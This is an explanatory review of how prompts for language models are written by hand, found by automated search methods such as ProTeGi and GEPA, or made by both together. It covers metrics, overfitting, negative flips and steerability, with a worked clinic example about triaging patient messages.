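# Combining human prompt design with automated prompt search: what it offers for control of language models in high-stakes use

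## How prompts are written, searched for and scored

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. In most practical uses, it receives an input that changes from case to case, such as a patient's record or a student's essay, and a prompt that stays the same and tells the model what to do with the input. A prompt may be a single sentence or run to several pages, with definitions, rules for hard cases, a required output format and a few solved examples. Changing it requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals, which helps explain why prompts have become a common way to adapt a general model to a particular job.

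At first people wrote nearly all prompts by hand, through trial and error. Since 2022 researchers have also built programs that write and test prompts, and some newer methods bring people back into that process. The choice of method matters most in high-stakes uses such as medicine and education, where a missed symptom can delay treatment or a wrong mark can hold a student back, and the person affected rarely sees the prompt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which reordering a prompt's sentences changed a model's diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema, although the models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old.

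### How much wording matters

Two prompts for the same task can produce different results. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two instructions for solving multi-step grade-school math problems and putting the final answer between markers. Llama-3.3-70B solved 37.6% of the test problems with one and 53.8% with the other. The weaker prompt is the one with an explicit instruction to break the problem into logical steps, so a sensible reader might well have chosen it.

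The largest reported differences between prompts come from older models. Sadrieh (2026) reviews this research in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* and cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Some of the reported effect came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 wordings of each prompt and compared rigid automatic scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether an answer matched the correct one in meaning. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across wordings was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point when a language model judged the answers.

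Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their own check with human annotators supports a weaker claim. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 wordings, and on a set of very hard science questions only 52% did. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change between right and wrong, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

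In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured those flips by rewording questions about 20 times each on average, discarding any rewording that changed the correct answer. Phi-4, an open model, solved 93.4% of a sample of math problems in their original form. It solved 99.2% in at least one form, but only 38.2% in every form. The last figure is a strict measure, because failing one version in 20 is enough to exclude a problem, and more rewordings would lower it further. Still, it shows that a single average is a poor guide to any one case.

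The effect is smaller in newer commercial models but has not gone away. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in score for each type of change. With typos, odd spacing and similar noise, the largest drop was about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5. With paraphrase, it was 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

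Evidence on how much wording affects the models of late 2026 is thin and mixed. In *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent an extraterrestrial creature, the average novelty score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 across six wordings of the request, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.1 to 5.1. Each rewording had only ten responses, so chance accounts for some of the spread. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 decision problems and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. Wording probably matters more in an open-ended creative task than in a choice between fixed options.

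Why should wording matter at all, if the meaning is the same? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer before it predicts the next word. An image classifier tends to pull similar inputs together as it does this. In the small language models that Liu and Chu examined, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart. To a first approximation, the difference in the log probability of an answer can be no larger than

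$$\lVert g \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

where $\Delta h$ is the distance vector between the two internal representations and $g$ measures how steeply the answer's log probability changes with the representation. A large bound permits a difference without forcing one. But when Liu and Chu artificially set $\Delta h$ to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, which suggests that the distance is part of the cause.

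### Prompt search as a mathematical problem

If nobody can reliably tell by reading which prompt will work best, the alternative is to try many and measure. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, put this as a problem of optimization, and later surveys use nearly the same statement. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is to find

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

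Here $p$ is a candidate prompt, $P$ is the set of all candidate prompts, and $M$ is the language model. Each of the $n$ labelled examples pairs an input $x_i$ (say, a student's answer) with the output $y_i$ that people consider correct (the teacher's mark). $M(p, x_i)$ is the model's output for that prompt and input. The function $s$ compares this output with the correct one and returns a number, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula averages those numbers, and $p^{*}$ is the prompt with the highest average.

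No program can solve this problem exactly, because there are too many possible texts to test. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes all practical methods as approximations. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to "soft" prompts, which are strings of numbers that a program feeds into the model in place of words. People cannot read these numbers, so soft prompts are of little use to anyone who wants to inspect or edit an instruction.

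The formula selects prompts only for what $s$ measures. If $s$ requires an exact match with a stored answer, a prompt can score higher by producing the expected format without making the answers any better. If $s$ doesn't measure tone, or scores a dangerous error the same as a trivial one, the search won't account for tone or severity. The winning prompt has the best average score, but it will usually handle some cases worse than a losing prompt would have. Sadrieh found that a single wording is rarely the best for every example, and that the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples.

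### The search cycle

Most automated prompt searches repeat the same few steps:

1. Propose a set of candidate prompts.
2. Run the model with each candidate on labelled examples.
3. Score the outputs.
4. Select the best candidates.
5. Propose new candidates based on them, and continue until the budget runs out or the score stops improving.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical recent version of automated prompt search. The search starts by running a basic prompt for the task on half of a set of 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples. A program collects the wrong answers and gives them, with the current prompt, to a language model that writes revised versions. The other half of the examples is used to select the best revision. After at most three rounds, the final prompt is tested on examples that were not used in the search.

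Running every candidate prompt on every example takes a lot of computation, so many programs try to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues tested each candidate on a few examples, then ran further tests only on the promising ones. Other methods keep several good prompts at once, in case the current best one can't be improved further.

Methods differ most in how they propose candidates. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic-based Search Algorithm in Automatic Instruction-focused Prompt Optimization*, classify them in more detail, but four approaches cover most of the field:

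- **Paraphrase.** A language model rewrites the best prompts so far in similar words, as in the 2022 method of Zhou and colleagues, who found that repeated rounds of this added little to a good first batch.
- **Evolution.** In the method of Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, a language model combines parts of two "parent" prompts and then alters the result at random, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to become parents.
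- **Reflection on errors.** A language model reads the mistakes a prompt made, explains them and rewrites the prompt, an approach that *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) helped to establish.
- **Choice of examples.** The program searches for the solved examples that help most when the prompt includes them, which *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) compared with rewriting the instruction.

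These methods from 2022 to 2024 are now dated, as are the gains their inventors reported. Guo and colleagues, for instance, tested on GPT-3.5 and on Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. The designs have lasted better, and the toolkit of Zehle and colleagues still includes the evolutionary method. Programs now often combine approaches. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), for example, used a widely available optimizer that varies the instruction and the solved examples together.

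### Development sets, test sets and overfitting

The winning prompt's score in a search is almost always too high. Suppose a program tests 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 examples, and each prompt is right 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts err independently, the luckiest will get about 45 of the 50 right, and the program will report a winner with 90% accuracy. The extra ten points are luck, so the winner's accuracy will fall back to about 80% on new cases.

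For this reason, careful studies divide their labelled examples into a development set (many papers say "validation set"), used to choose the prompt, and a test set, used only to evaluate the chosen prompt. Guo and colleagues, for example, picked the prompt with the highest development score and then reported its score on the test set.

Overfitting is improvement on the development set that does not carry over to unseen cases. It can happen by chance, or because a program that rewrites instructions in response to errors adds a rule that fits one odd example but worsens the model's answers on other cases. Small development sets make both problems worse. This especially affects medicine and education, where a specialist may need several minutes to label one case correctly.

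Zehle and colleagues found that automated search sometimes produced worse prompts than no search. They ran five search methods on two tasks and took the prompt with the best development score from each. They then compared these prompts on unseen test examples with the average of three plain prompts (short instructions without examples or search). On the math problems, the plain prompts averaged 78.1%, the best searched prompt scored 93.7%, and another searched prompt scored only 69.7%. On a five-level sentiment task, the plain prompts averaged 44.6% and the weakest searched prompt scored 42.0%. These failures were visible only on the test set, and the experiment cannot show whether the searches overfitted or found nothing good within their small budget of less than 15 cents per run.

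### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, is the most familiar score and often a poor one. Imagine a prompt that asks a model to flag medical records that mention a certain symptom. Of 1,000 records, 100 do mention it, so the prevalence (the share of cases in which the symptom is present) is 10%. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Symptom present | Symptom absent | Total |
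|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the record | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Yet a prompt that never flagged anything would reach 90%, and a search that maximized accuracy would prefer it. Other measures avoid this trap:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model finds: 80 / 100, or 80%.
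- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 810 / 900, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged records that really contain the symptom: 80 / 170, or about 47%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × (0.47 × 0.80) / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59. The harmonic mean stays low unless both are reasonably high. The prompt that flags nothing finds no true cases, and its F1 is conventionally 0.

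Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Here the graders are the model and a physician, whose judgments supplied the column totals. They agree on 89% of the records. The model flags 17% of records and the physician 10%, so if each flagged at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the prompt that flags nothing would get. Kappa is common in research on grading, where two teachers may give the same essay different marks and no single "true" mark exists.

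Prevalence can greatly change F1 even when the model's behavior stays the same. With sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, F1 is 0.84 on a development set where half the records contain the symptom. It falls to 0.59 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.14 at 1%, because false alarms from the many patients without the symptom outnumber the correctly detected cases. Researchers often build balanced sets because rare cases are hard to collect, but a score from such a set is a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital would face.

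The formula above averages scores for individual cases, but F1 and kappa are not averages of this kind. A search that uses either one computes a single score for the whole development set instead, and the rest of the cycle is unchanged.

### What people contribute to an "automatic" search

No prompt search is fully automatic. The toolkit of Zehle and colleagues requires a task description, a set of examples and a budget, and users can also supply starting prompts. Someone must also choose how to score prompts. Ramnath and colleagues point out that every method in their survey assumes the type of task is known, and that methods which run before deployment need evaluation examples that real projects often lack. Guo and colleagues started from prompts that people had written, to make use of what those people knew. A model judge can replace labels, but a person then has to tell it what counts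 as good.

These contributions come before the search begins, and that timing separates the three positions. In search alone, people define the task, label the examples and choose the score, and a program then generates and ranks prompts. When people work alone, they write the prompt, which may be plain, and may revise it after looking at results, but no program generates and ranks alternatives.

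A hybrid method is an automated search in which people also shape, steer, score, edit or approve the prompt. Ramnath and colleagues describe some early cases, including a method in which people wrote rules for the feedback that guides the search and another that replaced numeric scores with people's preferences between outputs. The boundary is somewhat vague. Starting with a generic prompt copied from a public collection hardly makes a search hybrid. A search comes closer if a cardiologist has written the criteria for heart failure into the starting prompt, and it is plainly hybrid if it stops after each round so that the cardiologist can strike out a bad rule.

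## What it means for a prompted model to be controllable

A prompted model is controllable to the extent that the people responsible for it can use the prompt to get the behavior they intend, change that behavior on purpose, keep it steady and undo a mistake. Controllability is different from accuracy, and a prompt can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Insights Generator* (2026) describes such a case, on a benchmark that checks answer cells for exact values. An automated editor revised the instructions of a model-based system and brought its test score to 0.80. In the next round, the editor added a sentence telling the model to write its best estimate when unsure rather than leave a cell empty, and the score fell to 0.58. Some cells were supposed to be empty, and 12 of the 13 new failures came from the model filling them in. The added sentence sounds sensible, and its effect could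 not have been predicted from the earlier score of 0.80.

### Four parts of control

Researchers define controllability in different ways, and most study one aspect of it at a time. The working definition below has four parts, drawn from their papers.

| Part of control | Simple measure |
|---|---|
| The model does what people intended on unseen cases | Score on the test set, with the most harmful type of error counted separately |
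| A requested change produces that change and little else | Share of targeted cases that improve, and share of all other cases whose answers change |
| Behavior stays stable under rewording, new data and new model versions | Share of answers that stay the same after a rewording or model update, and the difference in score between old and new data |
| People can read, predict and reverse changes to the prompt | Share of changed answers that a reader of the edit foresaw, and share of answers that return when someone restores the old prompt |

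Averaging these into one number makes little sense, because a model that gave the same answer whatever the prompt said would be perfectly stable but impossible to correct.

Two of the measures depend on counting answers that go from right to wrong, which researchers call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on upgrading image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as

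$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{new}} \neq y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the other two symbols are the answers before and after the change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of cases that the old model got right, which gives a higher rate for the same flips. Both versions work for a prompt edit as well as for a new model.

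### What a prompt can make a model do

Nobody can get a behavior from a model by prompting unless some prompt produces it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this with control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft. For a fixed input $x_0$, an output is reachable if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) makes the model produce it. If $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of reachable outputs, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of inputs and desired outputs when

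$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^{k}(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

In words, at most a share $\epsilon$ of the desired outputs are out of reach for prompts of that length.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make three early open models produce a chosen next token after a short passage from Wikipedia. They succeeded for more than 97% of the tokens that actually came next, and for at least 85% of the 75 tokens that each model rated most likely. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, they succeeded for 46% with Falcon-7b. These percentages are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that works. Sometimes four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely outputs into the most likely one. Short prompts can therefore help a user get a particular output, but slight changes to the text might also alter behavior that the user wants to keep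 stable.

They also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the component through which tokens in a model influence one another. A prompt of $k$ tokens cannot produce the desired output if, for any token of the input,

$$\lVert Y_{\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

Here $Y_{\perp}$ is the part of the layer's output from the input alone that is at right angles to the desired output. The factor $\gamma$ depends on the input, the layer's weights and the size of the numbers that represent tokens. Longer prompts can overcome a larger $Y_{\perp}$, but the theorem does not extend to a whole model.

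Controlling a medical tool requires much more than finding a string, possibly meaningless, that makes a model produce one token. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which an outcome counts as controllable only if it is reachable from nearly every starting point. They asked three small models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model how formal its story was. Within five turns, no model covered the full range without examples, but two of the three did with five examples in the prompt. A model that can cover the range may still miss the formality requested. A 14-billion-parameter model, given one try and no examples, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Control improved with model size, so frontier models would probably do better.

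The same paper gives a formula for how many runs such a test needs. To be 95% sure of seeing every one of ten outcomes that each occur at least 5% of the time, a tester needs log(0.05/10) / log(0.95), or 104 runs from each starting point. If the outcomes may be as rare as 1%, the tester needs 528, so a few trial runs give little evidence about rare errors.

Even when a good prompt exists, people may not find it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) split a user's shortfall into two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the ideal output and the best one the model can produce, and the steerability gap is the difference between that best output and what the user gets. To measure steerability alone, they showed people an output that the model had already produced and gave them five attempts to get it again. In a test with rewritten headlines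 and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separate raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. The last attempt beat the first only about half the time. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the target headline, which made the task harder than ordinary prompting.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far prompts move a model from its default. They put statements typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, into the prompt and then asked the model whether it would say other statements of that kind. Their index for steering toward a trait is

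$$\gamma^{+}_{k} = \frac{W(p,\hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k,\hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+},\hat{p}^{-})}$$

where $p$ is the default distribution of the trait, $p_k$ is the distribution after $k$ statements, and $\hat{p}^{+}$ and $\hat{p}^{-}$ are the two extremes. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into another. If a model starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a prompt moves it to 0.9, the index is about 0.2, and no prompt could push it above 0.3. Across 32 traits, a single statement moved Llama-3-8B by 0.22 toward a trait on average and by 0.56 away from it. Some of that asymmetry comes from where the model started, because a model already near one end has little room left.

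Prompting compares well with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers as it runs. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both at three levels of detail, from a broad aim (sound enthusiastic) to a required word ("hooray"). On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level, while the best activation steering method's score fell from 2.94 for broad aims to 1.72 for exact wording. A language model assigned the scores, and all the models tested were small.

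### Side effects of a requested change

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and measured four properties of the result: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each property runs from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^{*}$ the goal and $\hat{z}$ the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^{*}-\hat{z} \rVert$, which they split into

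$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^{*}-\hat{z})_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^{*}-z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^{*}-\hat{z})_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z}-z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is too much or too little of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, meaning movement at right angles to the request.

Suppose a teacher wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.5, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. Miscalibration is the error in difficulty divided by the requested change, which is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved, which is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. It is this high because formality changed as much as difficulty did. Among the models that Chang and colleagues tested, the lowest median orthogonality was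 0.718 without picking the best of several outputs. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly shrank.

On Llama-3.1-8B, adding detailed instructions and dropping the request to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe under every wording. Picking the best of several outputs reduced side effects, so the model could produce better rewrites but rarely did. The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, which leaves open whether an automated search that penalized side effects would do better. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are also well behind those of late 2026.

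Side effects may be predictable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) mapped how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open models, and could forecast much of the pattern. This may not carry over to prompt edits, which work differently.

An edit to a prompt can also have too little effect. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a default instruction, and the researchers compared the model's answers to 20 held-out questions before and after. With an ordinary interface, people changed 3.25 answers on average, and four participants changed none. People who built up test cases alongside the prompt changed 4.25 answers on average, and always at least one, though the difference in averages was not statistically significant.

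### Stability

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tests how rewording a prompt affects a model's labels. GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of a prompt for labelling work tasks as exposed to automation or not, keeping every definition and threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then labelled 1,000 tasks with each paraphrase, and between 84.3% and 88.7% of the labels matched the original labels. In a similar test, it would help to also rerun the original prompt unchanged, since some labels may differ between runs without any rewording.

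Testing a prompted model on new data requires comparing its scores across data sets, for example on records from two hospitals. Sensitivity and specificity suit this comparison better than F1, because F1 depends on prevalence, which may differ between the hospitals.

A model update can make an unchanged prompt perform worse. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy after an update, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Many updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task, so the prompt that won an earlier search might no longer be the best choice. Those models are old, but Sheng and Lu found the same kind of regression in later open models. On a set of programming tasks, the newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older one had solved, depending on the pair of versions.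 No single warning sign worked best across tasks and updates.

Behavior that a prompt doesn't specify is especially fragile. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. Models often met unstated requirements by default, but after a model update, accuracy was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

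### Reading, predicting and reversing an edit

A person can understand every word of a prompt edit and still be wrong about what it will do. The direct test is to show people the edit and a sample of cases, ask which answers will change, and then run the model to check. Vafa and colleagues used a related measure in an experiment with image generators. Raters compared each participant's first prompt with the target image and with the image the model made from that prompt. In 54% of cases, the prompt described the target better than it described the model's image, so a reader would have expected a different image from the one the model produced.

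Good records make edits easier to follow. *SEPO* (2026), an automated search method, tracks the cases that the last edit broke and notes what the edit did, such as adding or refining a rule, with a snippet of text showing where the change was made. The note is meant for the language model that proposes the next edit, but a person could read it too.

To reverse a prompt edit, developers need a copy of the old prompt, but Yang and colleagues point out that developers often change prompts with little version control. They also need the old model, because if the provider has replaced it, restoring the old prompt may not restore the old behavior.

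### An example with patient messages

A hypothetical clinic prompts a language model to sort patient messages into urgent and routine. The model misses too many urgent messages about chest pain, so someone adds a sentence to the prompt: "Reserve the urgent label for emergencies such as chest pain, pressure or tightness." The clinic then tests both versions of the prompt on 1,000 unseen messages.

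| Messages | Total | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, chest pain | 40 | 28 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Urgent, other | 60 | 54 | 42 | 2 | 14 |
| Routine | 900 | 810 | 846 | 56 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 892 | 924 | 67 | 35 |

The new prompt misses 22 urgent messages where the old one missed 18, even though the two numbers the clinic is most likely to check both improve. Accuracy rises from 89.2% to 92.4%, and sensitivity for chest pain rises from 70% to 90%. But the word "reserve" has made the model stricter about everything else, including signs of stroke and severe allergic reactions. Among the other urgent messages, the edit broke 14 answers and fixed 2, a split this uneven being likely to occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

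The negative flip rate is 35/1,000, or 3.5%, and 3.9% if the clinic divides by the 892 messages that the old prompt got right. The new sentence changed 102 answers, 92 of them on messages that had nothing to do with chest pain. A nurse who read the sentence and expected only chest-pain answers to change would have predicted about a tenth of the changes. Most of the other changes were improvements, mainly fewer false alarms, which the clinic may welcome. But nobody asked for them, and the same sentence also made the model miss 14 emergencies.

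The clinic can restore the old prompt and try a narrower sentence that only adds chest pain to the list of urgent symptoms. It would still have to rerun the whole test, because a request to change nothing else had little effect in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

### A fair comparison of the three methods

To claim that a hybrid method gives more control than people or programs alone, researchers need to compare all three on the same task. For the patient messages, one group of clinicians would write a prompt by hand, a search program would produce another, and a second group of clinicians would work with the same program. All three would use the same model, the same labelled development set and the same total budget, which would cover clinicians' hours, computing and re-testing after model changes. If the hybrid group labels extra messages along the way, the other two need the same number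 of extra labels. Otherwise, the experiment will measure the value of those labels. Assigning clinicians to the two groups at random makes it less likely that the better ones end up in one group.

Raters who had no part in writing or steering the prompts should then grade the outputs on unseen messages, without knowing which method produced them. Clinicians who guided a search would probably favor outputs that match their own preferences. Having two raters grade each message would make it possible to measure their agreement with a kappa score. Participants' feeling of control is a separate outcome and cannot replace these grades.

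One round of grading tests only the first part of control. After the groups finish, each should receive the same surprise request, such as catching more chest-pain cases, and the same budget to meet it. The researchers can then count the answers that each group's changes fixed or broke, reword the prompts, move them to a newer model version, and ask outsiders to predict what each edit will do. They should repeat these tests on several models, because paraphrasing a prompt changed which model performed best in a study of 20 models that Sadrieh cites.

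The design also has to account for luck, since anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually find a better one. In the image experiment, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any result. With the same number of tries, this blind rewriting produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved, and with 20 tries it produced 87%. A test of hybrid methods could include a similar check by giving the search program generic advice instead of the clinicians' advice.

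The hybrid claim is supported only if the combined group beats both handwritten prompts and search alone. If it beats handwritten prompts but only ties with search alone, the improvement is due to the search, and the test detects no added benefit from the clinicians' time.

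## The case for letting a program write the prompt

People who favor search alone think a program should write the prompt, because they doubt that expertise in a field helps anyone word one. A cardiologist can say which patients have heart failure, but medical training doesn't teach which of two equally clear sentences will lead a particular model to recognize those patients. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) describes DSPy, a programming library in which developers declare the inputs, the outputs and the score, and an optimizer writes the prompt.

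Automated search also tests wordings more thoroughly than most people would. A person tends to try a few versions on a few cases and remember the striking failures. A program can test dozens of versions on labelled examples and score them all the same way. This consistency matters when a hospital compares models. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, cite earlier research suggesting that specialized medical models often receive more prompt engineering than the general models they are compared with. If a program writes every model's prompt under the same rules, no model has the advantage of a more careful prompt writer.

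Direct comparisons give this view some support. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested two open reasoning models on 250 competition math problems. A prompt written by hand from standard advice raised accuracy from 85.2% to 87.2% on one model and from 82.8% to 86.8% on the other. Prompts from GEPA, an automated search, reached 90.8% and 90.4%. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from prompts that engineers had refined by hand for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. It raised accuracy by 1.5 points on one set of tests and 2.8 on another, but the new prompt was about 4.5 times as long. Neither comparison involved doctors or teachers, whose knowledge might help more in their own fields than prompting advice does in competition math.

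### The reflection loop

A search that reflects on a prompt's errors works in a loop. In ProTeGi, the 2023 method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, one round goes like this:

1. **Sample errors.** The program runs the current prompt on a random batch of labelled examples and collects the wrong answers in groups of four.
2. **Write a critique.** A language model reads the prompt with a group of errors and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
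3. **Edit the prompt.** The model rewrites the prompt once for each reason, then paraphrases each rewrite twice.
4. **Keep the best candidates.** The program scores up to eight new versions of each current prompt and carries the best four into the next round.

Like a gradient in ordinary machine learning, the critique gives a direction in which to change the prompt. Beam search, which keeps several candidate prompts at once, reached an F1 of 0.85 on detecting jailbreaks (messages meant to get an AI system to break its own rules). Following only the best prompt reached 0.82 with the same number of model calls.

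Four current prompts can produce 32 new ones in a round. To save tests, ProTeGi borrows a rule from research on slot machines with unknown payouts. It next tests the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples it has faced, $t$ counts the steps of testing, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for a prompt with few tests, so a new prompt gets a chance, and it shrinks as evidence builds up. With a budget of 50 tests per prompt, this rule led to an F1 of 0.85 on jailbreaks. Dividing the tests equally led to 0.77.

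Critiques can be wrong. In one case, the model failed to flag a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques for a school project. According to the critique, the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The rewritten prompt had the model decide whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. Defenders of search can reply that such an edit does little harm, because the new prompt would do badly on most other jailbreaks and the program would drop it. This is a good answer as long as the score can be trusted, because nothing else in the loop checks whether an edit makes sense.

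ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four tasks: detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, false political statements and Arabic sarcasm. Engineers had written the starting prompts in one quick pass, so the result doesn't show an improvement over careful human work. Performance on test examples peaked after about three rounds, which suggests that later rounds began to overfit or that few useful edits remained.

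### What GEPA adds

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is now a standard point of comparison for new methods. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the reflection loop but gave the reflecting model more information. It receives the full transcript of each attempt and, where possible, text that explains the score, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the model should have found. The program tests each rewritten prompt on the same three examples that led to the rewrite, and runs it on the full development set only if the score improves.

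The most important change is in which prompts survive. ProTeGi keeps those with the best overall scores. GEPA instead looks at each development case separately and keeps every prompt that has the highest score on at least one case. It then removes any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere. A made-up example with three prompts and four cases shows the difference:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | Cases led |
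|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.53 | 1 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 |

A beam search that keeps two prompts would choose A and C, which succeed and fail on the same cases. GEPA drops C, which is not the best on any case, and keeps B, the only prompt that handles case 4. It then picks a prompt to rewrite at random, weighting each by the number of cases on which it does best, so it picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The search can then build on whatever B gets right.

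Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by changing only the way the program selected prompts. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 5.1 for beam search and 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

However, the rule applies only during the search. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score, which is still A in the example. If case 4 is a patient having a stroke, the clinic receives a prompt that misses the stroke, even though the search found one that catches it.

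In their main experiment, Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition math, fact-checking, and answering users' questions without leaking private details. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an older optimizer that chooses instructions and solved examples together, reached 58.7 with a similar budget. On Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, and MIPROv2 reached 47.8. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points when used unchanged, so at least some of what the search finds can work on a different model.

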